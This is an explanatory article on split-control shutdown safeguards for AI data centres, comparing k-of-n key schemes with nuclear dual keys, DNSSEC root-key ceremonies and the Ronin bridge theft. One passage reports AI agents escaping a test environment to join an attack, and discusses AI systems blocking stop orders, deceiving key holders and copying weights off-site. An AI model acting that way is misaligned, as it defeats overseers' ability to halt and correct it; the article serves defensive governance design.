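# Two-key and other split-control safeguards for AI data centres

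## What split control is and what it would guard against

Split control of an AI data centre means that more than one independent party has a say over whether its chips run or stop. The chips supply compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Ordinarily, the company operating the chips decides alone when to switch them on and off. Under split control, it would need another party's consent, or another party could block its decision. The parties whose consent counts are called key holders. A key may be a metal key, a secret number used to sign digital messages, or a legal power.

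Split control has long been used in other fields, and the best-known case is nuclear weapons that two people had to release together. For AI it is still mostly a proposal, and no AI data centre appears to run under a full two-key scheme. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty ways of controlling AI hardware and rated joint approval of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, because nobody had built a prototype.

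An ordinary off-switch, meaning any mechanism that can halt AI chips, a cluster or a whole site, leaves open who may use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a switch helps only if people notice the danger in time, can find the machines responsible and can stop them without causing something worse, and that any plan has to settle who can authorise the stop. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats stopping as an institution, with rules about who may act and on what evidence. His opening example is a man who fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although anyone could have pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. This was a missed stop, meaning a necessary shutdown that did not happen.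 The same button can also produce a false stop, an unwarranted shutdown, as when someone presses it for no reason and the jolt injures riders. Split control has two forms, and the choice between them determines whether each error becomes more or less likely.

### Permission to run and orders to stop

Split control can require permission to run, where the chips work only while the required holders keep consenting, or an order to stop, where the chips work until the required holders tell them to halt. If two holders must act together, either one can stop the site in the first case by refusing consent, and can keep it running in the second by refusing to give the order.

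Suppose the company that owns a site holds one key and a national regulator holds the other. A fire kills the regulator's officer and destroys the key. If the site needs continued permission from both holders to run, it shuts down when the regulator's last consent expires, even though nothing is wrong with the AI. If the site runs until both holders order it to stop, it keeps running and nobody can halt it through the scheme. A severed cable has the same effects until the regulator is reconnected.

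Coercion works differently, because a coerced key holder still responds. If both keys are needed to keep the site running, someone who forces the regulator to refuse permission can shut it down, but forcing the regulator to grant permission has no effect while the company refuses. If both keys are needed to stop the machines, forcing the regulator to refuse keeps them running, and forcing it to order a stop has no effect unless the company also uses its key.

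Designers who worry about chips in hostile hands require permission to run because, as Petrie (2025) observes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's chips would need regular signed permission and would stop when it ran out. The drawback is that a broken connection looks just like a refusal. Petrie's remedy is permission that lasts for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But the longer each permission lasts, the longer the site can keep running after a holder has refused, unless there is a separate way to stop it at once. How to handle a holder who does not respond is still an open question, according to Ansari's review.

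### The k-of-n rule

The usual way to deal with a missing holder is to appoint more holders than the rule requires. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can together authorise an action, so a two-of-three rule still works if one holder is missing.

Metal locks quickly become impractical when any k of n holders must be able to open something together. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They need at least 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir used arithmetic instead. When two holders are required, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point is consistent with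 every possible height, so its holder learns nothing. For larger k, the line is replaced by a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which k points determine. Shamir recommended setting n at 2k − 1, which means three holders when k = 2. If one piece is then lost and a thief copies one of the other two, the owners can still recover the secret but the thief cannot.

The number of people who must agree to an action also determines how many can block it. If k of n must agree, then any n − k + 1 of them can block the action by refusing. If everyone must agree, each member has a veto, which Shamir warned could "paralyze the activities of the group". If two of three must agree, any two can act and any two can block. The two forms of split control then give the same result as long as all three holders answer, because two holders who want the site off can shut it down under either form. The results can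 differ only when a holder doesn't answer. If one holder wants to stop, one wants to continue and the third is unreachable, a site that needs two permissions to run halts, while a site that needs two stop orders keeps running.

Requiring a minimum number of key holders to agree is not enough when the holders belong to rival camps. If two Americans and two Russians hold keys and any two of the four can act, either country can act without the other. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990), who worked at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, described schemes with a separate quota for each side. His example was a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must all agree, and extra Americans cannot make up for a missing Russian.

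### How often each rule gets it wrong

Invented numbers show how sharply reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose the holders err independently, and each wrongly calls for a stop in 1% of the cases where the site should keep running and fails to call for one in 10% of the cases where it should stop.

Suppose each holder, judging independently, wrongly calls for a stop in 1% of safe cases and overlooks the danger in 10% of dangerous ones. If both of two holders must permit running, either one can cause a false stop, so the false-stop rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A stop is missed only if both overlook the danger, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of dangerous cases. If instead both must order the stop, false stops drop to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, but missed stops rise to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, nearly double the rate for a single holder. Letting any two of three holders order the stop gives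 about 0.03% false stops and 2.8% missed ones.

Those sums assume that each holder's misses are independent of the others'. Reliability engineers have a standard correction for this, which *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It treats a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, as failures that strike every component at once. If beta is one fifth, 2 percentage points of each holder's 10% miss rate are shared by all holders, and the other 8 remain independent. With two holders who must both permit running, missed stops rise from 1% to roughly 2% + (8% × 8%), or about 2.6%.

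| Rule | False stops | Missed stops | Missed stops if a fifth share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder decides alone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must permit running | 1.99% | 1% | about 2.6% |
| Both of two must order the stop | 0.01% | 19% | about 17% |
| Any two of three can order the stop | about 0.03% | 2.8% | about 3.8% |
| Any two of four can order the stop | about 0.06% | about 0.4% | about 2.2% |

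The last row comes from nuclear power. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter from the American nuclear regulator, explains why the reactors it describes shut down when any two of four sensor channels detect trouble. Under a one-of-two rule, a single faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown. A two-of-three rule prevents this, but testing a channel means setting it to "stop", so during the test any one of the others can trip the reactor. A fourth channel lets engineers take one out of service and still have two-of-three. These reactors also shut down if the protection system loses power, so they combine a vote on stopping with a rule that the absence of a signal stops the machine. Data centre designers could use the same combination.

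With independent errors, the four-holder rule beats two-holder permission in both columns. The last column shows the limit of adding holders, since missed stops cannot fall below the 2% that all holders share. Rausand and Lundteigen list things that tie failures together, including the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Key holders' errors would also be tied together, for example by reliance on the same monitoring feed or intelligence report. A safety standard that Rausand and Lundteigen cite puts beta between 1% and 10% for sensors, so the value of one fifth used here is high for equipment, though it may well be too low for officials who all read the same briefing.

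Whether a missed stop or a false stop is the greater worry depends on how much harm each does and how often danger is real. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz show in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) that a committee requiring more approvals accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and that the best threshold depends on the quality of the projects and the errors members tend to make. For a data centre, the "project" is to keep running. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, requiring both holders to permit running is better than requiring both to order a stop once a missed stop does more than about 110 times as much harm as a false one. A catastrophe would easily exceed that ratio, but a mishap that engineers could clean up in an afternoon probably would not.

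The number of decisions also matters. If holders had to renew their consent every day, and a false-stop rate of 1.99% applied separately to each renewal, there would be about seven needless shutdowns a year. An operator who had that many would soon look for a way to bypass the scheme.

Nobody has run such a scheme, so there are no real error rates for key holders. The nearest evidence suggests that missed stops are the more common error. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nothing had stopped the system. That figure does not measure inattention by key holders, because in some of those incidents no stop was possible and in others nobody had the authority to order one.

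### Five places to attach a lock

Control can attach at five points in and around a data centre.

- **Chip:** the processor itself can refuse to work without a current chip licence, a signed message that lets it run for a set time or amount of computation.
- **Job-scheduling software:** the programs that hand out work to the chips can reject or end a job, and cloud companies already suspend customers in much this way.
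- **Network:** limits on the links between chips could keep them from combining for a very large training run, though Ansari notes that newer training methods need far less communication and so weaken this lever.
- **Building power:** an operator can cut the main and backup supplies or unplug particular servers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that cutting everything also takes down any unrelated computers in the building.
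- **Grid:** a utility or government can stop delivering electricity, which leaves a site with its own generators running until the fuel is gone.

Chips can run only if the path is open at all five points, so a double lock at any one of them splits the power to run, provided that nobody can get around it. Closing a single point stops the chips, so a scheme meant to prevent one party from shutting the site down alone has to cover all five. Otherwise, whoever controls the building's breakers, for example, could shut it down even if the scheduler requires two signatures. A lock is easiest to get around in software, which whoever occupies the building can replace. It is hardest to get around inside the chip, where Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits that each check for permission.

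### Which form suits which threat

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) names loss of control, misuse, war and concentration of power as dangers that an international halt to frontier AI would address. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours such a halt. When choosing a split-control safeguard, it is more useful to ask who might misbehave and which keys that party already has than to ask which of these dangers is involved.

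One threat is an AI system that its operator cannot stop. Perez recounts that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI programs that act by themselves, escaped a test environment and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face's defenders shut the attackers out but could not tell who had sent them, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own. Requiring the holders to keep renewing permission to run suits this threat better than relying on them to order a stop. A system that blocked messages between the holders and the chips would cut off its own permission and shut down, whereas blocking an order to stop would keep it running. It could still deceive the holders into renewing. Perez warns that a capable agent can corrupt the evidence on which a decision to stop rests, and in the OpenAI case holders who did not know whose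 agents were attacking would presumably have gone on consenting. Short permissions and separate sources of evidence would help. Neither form of control can stop copies that have already left the data centre. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown fairly straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but doubt that it is feasible once the system has spread widely across personal computers.

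Theft or seizure of a site is the clearest reason to make chips depend on renewed permission to run. Anyone who takes the building controls its cables and switches and can ignore any order, but the chips would stop working when their last permission ran out, as long as enough of the keys were held elsewhere. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret group, with perhaps a billion dollars to spend, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

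Guarding against a company head or a government that wants to use compute alone also requires a system in which chips need permission to run, with at least one keyholder whom the company head or government cannot dismiss or command. Two executives who answer to the same chief are in effect one keyholder. The same may be true of a company and a regulator under one determined government, which is an argument for a keyholder abroad. The power to stop compute can also be abused. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until July 1. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, so whether this was a false stop is contested. The order restricted access to models rather than the use of chips, but it shows how much one government can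 halt by itself. Anyone who fears such unilateral stops more than a runaway system will want stop orders to require a second signature.

Under an agreement between states, a state suspected of breaking it may hold one of the keys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers clusters with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. If stopping such a cluster required orders from both the accuser and the accused, the accused would refuse and keep running it. Requiring both states' permission to run the cluster would prevent this, but it would also let each state shut down the other's industry over an unrelated dispute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences signed by all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Under a majority rule, no single state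 has a veto, but a state that expects to be outvoted has little reason to join.

The argument against requiring permission to run is that an attacker could capture the switch. If every holder must consent, an attacker can shut down the site by stealing or jamming one key, and Petrie notes that destroying all the keys would disable the chips permanently. If the site instead runs until two holders order it to stop, a thief with one key cannot shut it down. But if there are only two holders, he can prevent a stop. Requiring any two of three holders addresses both problems, because a thief with one key can neither halt the site alone nor keep the other two holders from halting it. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that someone who collected enough keys would control only some of the chips.

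## Nuclear weapons that needed two keys or a code

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England. Each missile had a range of 1,500 miles and carried a 1.44-megaton warhead. Firing one took a key from each country. This is the nuclear arrangement most like a data centre where two governments must both consent.

### Two keys to one missile

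The British government, under political pressure at home, disliked an American proposal to staff the missile sites with US servicemen. A US law, the McMahon Act, kept the warheads under American control, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. So Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, American officers kept custody of the warheads, and the two governments agreed in February 1958 to decide jointly on any launch.

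Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, reconstructed the procedure from archives and from letters by former RAF officers. The British officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The British officer took orders from the Air Ministry in London through RAF Bomber Command, and the American officer from Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and missiles. On paper, then, neither officer could launch an armed missile alone.

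In practice the British veto was the stronger of the two, even though the Americans owned the warheads, because the British staffed the sites. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another former launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intent. Twigge and Scott think it just possible that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis without American consent, but almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal, because only one American serviceman took part in the launch procedure.

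The American key also became a more important safeguard than originally planned. The first plans put the warheads in central storage, away from the missiles. But a Thor missile would then have needed 57 hours to get ready if its warhead was at Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the two governments gave up separate storage. America's continued claim to exclusive custody was questioned in a memorandum to the US Secretary of State that month, because "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

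The keys controlled firing but not the preparations for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The American officers at the sites would have noticed, but their keys gave them no say in it. They normally kept their keys in a safe, but during the crisis they wore them round their necks, as the British did. Nobody ever gave a real order to fire, so neither side ever had occasion to use its veto.

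### Locks that open to a number

The United States also worried about who could fire weapons other than Thor. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would use them. These locks became known as permissive action links. Thor, which was about to leave service, never got them.

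Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four things such a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before. It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirement that the United States stay in control, prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle, and make a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures had partly dealt with the deranged individual, and that the locks available in 1962 would deter unauthorised use by the troops holding the weapons. He did not think those locks could fully defeat a seizure, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to get round the lock.

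The lock is a switch that responds to a preset number. Entering the number makes the weapon operable, but the crew must still arm and fire it in the usual way. Without the number, those steps don't work. For some bombs that were hard to convert, Wiesner described a cruder stopgap, a mechanical combination lock covering the socket for a plug needed to arm the bomb.

Control is then split between whoever holds the weapon and whoever holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could keep the code. In an emergency, it could even go to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the readiness and degree of control that existed before the locks.

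Early electromechanical versions took four digits, which gives 10,000 possible codes. A thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. Later models prevented this by limiting the number of attempts. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapon design, lists a four-digit model that locked users out after too many wrong tries until somebody reset it, followed by models with six and then twelve digits. If a lock allowed five guesses, for example, a thief would have one chance in 2,000 against four digits and one in 200 billion against twelve.

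This arithmetic doesn't matter if the code is written on the door, and the Air Force had a reason to want the code to be that easy to find. Under the rule in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it and never otherwise. A code helps prevent unauthorised detonation, but it also adds one more thing that can go wrong when the President has given the order.

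The best-known example concerns Minuteman, the long-range missile that the United States keeps in silos at home. The lock was a panel in the underground launch centre, not a device in the warhead. The panel had to send the missiles an unlocking code before they would respond to the crew's launch keys. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, said that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. In his account, the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman.

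The documents support Blair's account. In his reply to the denial, Blair (2015) quoted a 1973 technical manual under which the panel's dials stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and a launch checklist with no step for changing them. He also quoted Strategic Air Command's history for 1977. The command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep during a shift, and to make that safe it had to remove the unlocking code from the launch centre and send it with the launch order. So until 1977 the crew had everything they needed for a launch in the room, whether or not the code was all zeros. Crews now need codes from outside to enable the missiles, and must then cast what Air Force Global Strike Command calls a launch vote.

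### Britain chooses a promise over a key

In December 1979, NATO decided to base 464 American cruise missiles in five European countries unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Britain agreed to take 160. The United States would own and operate them, and no British officer would hold a key. The British government relied instead on a 1951 understanding that using American bases in Britain in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision". Winston Churchill and President Truman had reaffirmed this understanding in 1952.

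By early 1983 this had become a political problem. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, records a February debate in which William Rodgers, a former defence minister, called for a dual key. He meant that nobody could launch a missile or arm its warhead unless the President and the Prime Minister each decided to, and American and British personnel each carried out their own leader's decision in the firing system. David Penhaligon, another opposition member, wanted the Prime Minister to have a physical "No". He said that under the existing arrangements a maverick President could fire the missiles whatever the British government did.

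Rodgers also objected to the wording. The Thor agreement had covered the decision to launch, whereas the older understanding covered the use of bases, and cruise missiles were designed to leave their bases by road. He asked whether "use of bases" included launching and arming a missile. Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, would not go into detail but insisted that the understanding meant a joint decision, not just consultation. Hansard's *Cruise Missiles* records the Defence Secretary, Michael Heseltine, later telling the Commons that it also covered firing away from the bases. David Owen, a former Foreign Secretary, argued that Thor's key had won public confidence and that polls suggested a key for cruise would do the same.

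In public, the government based its case on experience and cost. Every new Prime Minister and President had renewed the understanding, and American bombers had flown from Britain under it for thirty years. Ministers said dual keys had only existed where the host country owned the missile or other means of delivery, so Britain would have to buy the cruise missiles and provide well over 1,000 extra servicemen. Heseltine put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years. The cost argument was weak because the government had not discussed with the Americans whether they still required Britain to buy the missiles. When Rodgers asked about this, Blaker said the government had not raised it because it was satisfied with things as they were.

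Ministers gave different reasons in private. Cost does not appear in the minutes of their discussion on 8 March, the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983). They thought a dual key would make the missiles a weaker deterrent, and that asking for one would look like an attempt to restrain the Americans, which might damage the trust on which Britain's purchase of the Trident missile system depended. They also expected that Italy would then want a key. West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in control of missiles able to reach the Soviet Union, and had agreed to take them only if another European country did so on similar terms, so NATO's whole plan might collapse.

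The ministers also doubted that a key would achieve much, because a President who expected Britain to refuse could use one of the many other weapons under sole American control.

The British did consider safeguards stronger than a promise but short of a physical key. Under one proposal, an order to fire would not be valid until the Prime Minister's consent reached the base through a separate British channel. Another concerned the power of NATO's supreme commander to send the missiles off base in an emergency without political approval. According to the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), the minutes of a meeting on 28 March, Heseltine suggested that the RAF officer travelling with the missiles and the Ministry of Defence police at the bases should report any such move at once, so that London could try to have the order changed. He did not intend to tell the Americans about these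 instructions. The same minutes describe Thor as an "unhelpful precedent" and leave open the option of requesting a dual key if domestic pressure became too great.

NZPA-Reuter's *'Dual key' for U.K. cruises* reported that in July the government was still publicly promising that nobody would launch the missiles without the Prime Minister's agreement. A government could similarly rely on an AI company's promise to consult it, and station inspectors at the data centre to report on it. The inspectors might give the government time to object, but they could not stop the machines.

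### How far the comparison with AI holds

In September 2026 Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who used to write nuclear war plans, argued on the conservative opinion site Townhall that AI policy should borrow from the whole of nuclear practice. For the most dangerous systems he wants a named human who remains accountable, audit trails, testing before deployment, the legal ability to shut a system down, and "dual control where the harm is irreversible". He would not copy state ownership, because private companies build frontier AI and he thinks a government monopoly is impossible and incompatible with a free economy.

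Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly, within half an hour of the order, whereas an AI model does it later and indirectly, when people misuse what a company has released. Nuclear history also has no equivalent to releasing a powerful tool that the public can use and improve. But she finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. The US President alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

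The codes and the second crew member are meant to prevent a launch without a genuine order. They don't let anyone block an order from the President because they think it is unwise. Thor was different because a separate government controlled each key. If both of a company's key holders report to the chief executive, the company has copied Minuteman's arrangement and is protected only against a rogue employee.

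A data centre differs most from a missile in its daily use. A missile sits idle, so keeping its keys in a safe costs its owner nothing day to day. A data centre earns money around the clock, so its owner loses money as soon as a key holder withholds consent or fails to respond. The nuclear record is discouraging, because even without commercial pressure, the Thor warheads went onto the missiles to save hours and the Minuteman code stayed in the launch centre until 1977. A data centre's operator would have a commercial reason to ask for similar arrangements, such as consent that lasts for months or a spare key in the control room.

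Thor's officers would also have known when they had to decide, because an order would have arrived. No such signal arrives when a running AI system becomes dangerous, and the safeguard may have to interrupt work already under way. Thor's keys were meant to let either side refuse, so their nearest equivalent in a data centre is a rule that the system runs only with both parties' permission. The second key could instead be required only for single steps that somebody must propose in advance, such as starting a very large training run or publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Publishing weights fits Maness's condition well because it cannot be undone.

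A host also has time to study the lock. The accident with the American keyway happened within about 18 months of the first Thor squadron becoming operational, and the man who leaned on it wasn't trying to defeat it. A government or company hosting AI chips might have them for years, with skilled engineers and spare chips to practise on. This is close to the seizure problem that Wiesner could not solve without self-destruction.

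Self-destruction and lockouts are also easier to accept in a warhead than in a data centre. If a thief's wrong guesses disable a bomb, the owner loses one weapon and the thief gains nothing, but the same safeguard in a data centre would let a saboteur shut it down by deliberately entering wrong codes. Chips that check digital signatures could avoid this by ignoring invalid messages. They wouldn't need to limit attempts, because a well-designed signature is too hard to guess.

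The British ministers' doubt about alternatives applies more strongly to AI. If Britain had refused a strike, the President would have needed another missile or bomber within range of the target. A company refused permission at a data centre could copy the model's weights to another site and continue there if it had enough chips outside the scheme.

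## Shared signing keys on the internet and how they have failed

The internet provides much more evidence of how shared keys hold up in use than the Thor missiles, whose two keys nobody ever turned in earnest. Since 2010, a group of outsiders has helped unlock the key that secures the internet's domain name system, usually four times a year. Cryptocurrency companies rely on shared keys daily to guard large sums.

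### Signatures and two ways to share them

A digital signature is a number attached to a message. It shows that whoever holds a secret number, the private key, approved exactly that message. The signer's computer reduces the message to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A toy version of RSA, the method behind the internet's root key, shows how signing works. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose fingerprint is 2, the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 29 to the 3rd power and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2, the same as the fingerprint. If somebody has altered the message so that its fingerprint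 is 5, the remainder no longer matches the fingerprint. A forger could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. The real root key uses a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody is known to be able to factor it.

The owner of an important private key usually keeps it in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs data internally without revealing the key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a post by one of the DNS root's key holders, explains that the module can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

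There are two common ways to split the authority to sign. In the first, each holder has their own complete key, and a lock opens only after it counts enough valid signatures. This leaves a record of who signed. In the second, the owner divides one key into shares using Shamir's method. Somebody then has to combine the shares to sign, so one machine briefly holds the whole key. Newer methods avoid this by letting each holder compute part of the signature separately.

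### A ceremony for the root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its original design had little protection against forged answers, which can send people to a fake website or redirect their email. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers. The root key authenticates the keys one level down, such as the key for .com, and those authenticate the keys below them. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can hold a copy of the root's public key and reject any answer whose signatures don't lead back to it.

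ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates internet names, controls the root key through an affiliate that operates as IANA. The root key is used mainly to sign a separate working key. Verisign, an American company, holds the working key and uses it to sign the root's contents every day. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) bars anyone who helps control one of these keys from helping control the other.

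Signing takes place at a ceremony in one of two secure buildings, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. It needs at least seven people:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
- Two safe controllers open a safe each. One safe holds the security modules and a laptop, and the other holds a set of deposit boxes.
- Three of the building's seven crypto officers, who are the outside key holders, unlock their own deposit boxes with metal keys. Each takes out a smart card, and the three cards together activate the module.

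The cards also need a PIN, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets at 11223344 for every card. The number is as simple as Minuteman's eight zeros, but security here never depended on keeping it secret, because a thief who knows the PIN still needs three cards from locked boxes.

Crypto officers cannot be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current officers, seven for each building, from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. They confirm that the people in the room follow the procedure and sign only what they are supposed to sign, but they don't judge whether the root's contents are right.

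The signing machine never connects to a network, so staff carry Verisign's request to it on removable media. Before they load the request, they check its fingerprint with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call. If someone has tampered with the request on the way, the fingerprints will differ. IANA also broadcasts the ceremony live, publishes the audit footage and pays an outside accounting firm to examine the whole operation every year.

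If both modules in a building fail, the other building has working copies. If every module is lost, encrypted backups of the key remain in the safes, and seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that decrypts them. Any five of them can restore that key. They keep their shares in different parts of the world, and each must prove once a year that they still have theirs. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of these shares, died in 2021, which left six holders, one more than needed, until a successor took his place in 2022.

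IANA designed the combinations of people so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. On that assumption, the chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Each safe has two possible controllers, and the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75%. With one administrator and one witness at 5% each, multiplying the probabilities for all the roles gives about 1 in 11 million, though a larger pool of administrators or witnesses would raise the probability. The calculation also assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'.

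### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, contractors were replacing the locks on the two safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. One old lock failed when they tried to open it for the last time, and a locksmith had to drill into the safe. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), by a crypto officer who was there, reports that a job expected to take a few hours took two days. Three crypto officers, the minimum required, could change their travel plans and stay. The ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February, three days late.

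No internet user would have noticed the February delay. Each ceremony normally produces signatures for a whole quarter, and IANA's rules require it to happen at least 33 days before that quarter begins. The delayed signatures were not needed until April, and ICANN could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia.

The root is therefore a permission-to-run system with a very long permit. If the crypto officers stopped attending, the last signatures would eventually expire and resolvers that check them would reject the root's answers. But a crypto officer who changed their mind the day after a ceremony could do nothing about the signatures already made, which last for about four months. The jammed safe was harmless because of this long delay, which would also make the same design useless for stopping a dangerous AI system.

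Two months later the pandemic kept the outside holders from travelling. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN considered drilling out the deposit boxes. Instead, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four crypto officers sent in their metal keys and staff stood in for them. The ceremony produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony would be possible.

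This kept the system running but suspended the split, because one organisation had everything it needed to sign at that ceremony. The decision was defensible, since the holders had agreed to it and ICANN announced it publicly. A data centre operator would be tempted to do the same whenever a key holder was hard to reach, probably with less publicity.

### Changing the root key

Replacing the root key is much slower than replacing a person, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key before the old one stops signing. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that ICANN generated the latest key in April 2024 and added it to the root in January 2025, but the key did not take over until 11 October 2026. A resolver that updates itself accepts a new key only if the old key has signed it and it has stayed published for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)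 points out that an attacker trying to introduce a false key would therefore have to keep control for more than a month.

The change went largely to plan. In *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relayed ICANN's 15 October announcement that the switch was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated complaints. An administrator described failed lookups and stuck email on older servers, and the owner of a home router said its software had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

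This was only the second replacement since 2010. IANA's 2020 rules called for a new key as required or after five years of operation, but the old key was used for eight. IANA's list of ceremonies shows that ICANN generated a replacement in April 2023. It never used that key and generated another a year later, when it also introduced new security modules. So even an organisation that rehearses in public and has no commercial reason to delay can fall years behind. To avoid ending up like that router, AI chips that check for signed licences would also need a way to learn a new public key.

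In an emergency, ICANN can publish an interim key within 48 hours. If the old key were lost, operators would then have at least 30 days to install the new one.

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Ronin was a payment network for players of the online game Axie Infinity. Its developer, the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis, ran a "bridge" that held players' cryptocurrency while they used the equivalent on Ronin. The bridge released money when any five of the nine computers that approved transactions, called validators, had signed.

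On 23 March 2022 thieves used five valid signatures to take about $620 million from the Ronin bridge. Sky Mavis, the company that built the bridge, ran four of its nine validators, and the thieves got those keys by breaking into the company's systems. The fifth signature belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate community organisation. The DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021, when the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the thieves could get that signature through Sky Mavis too. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user complained that they couldn't withdraw money. In April the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group and APT38, hacking groups linked to North Korea.

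Suppose an attacker had an independent 5% chance of compromising each of nine validators. The chance of compromising five or more would be about 1 in 30,000. If breaking into one company yields five signatures, and the attacker has the same 5% chance of breaking in, the chance of getting five signatures that way is 1 in 20.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight. This made theft harder but also meant any two of the nine validators could block withdrawals by refusing or failing to sign. Adding validators independent of the company addressed the cause more directly.

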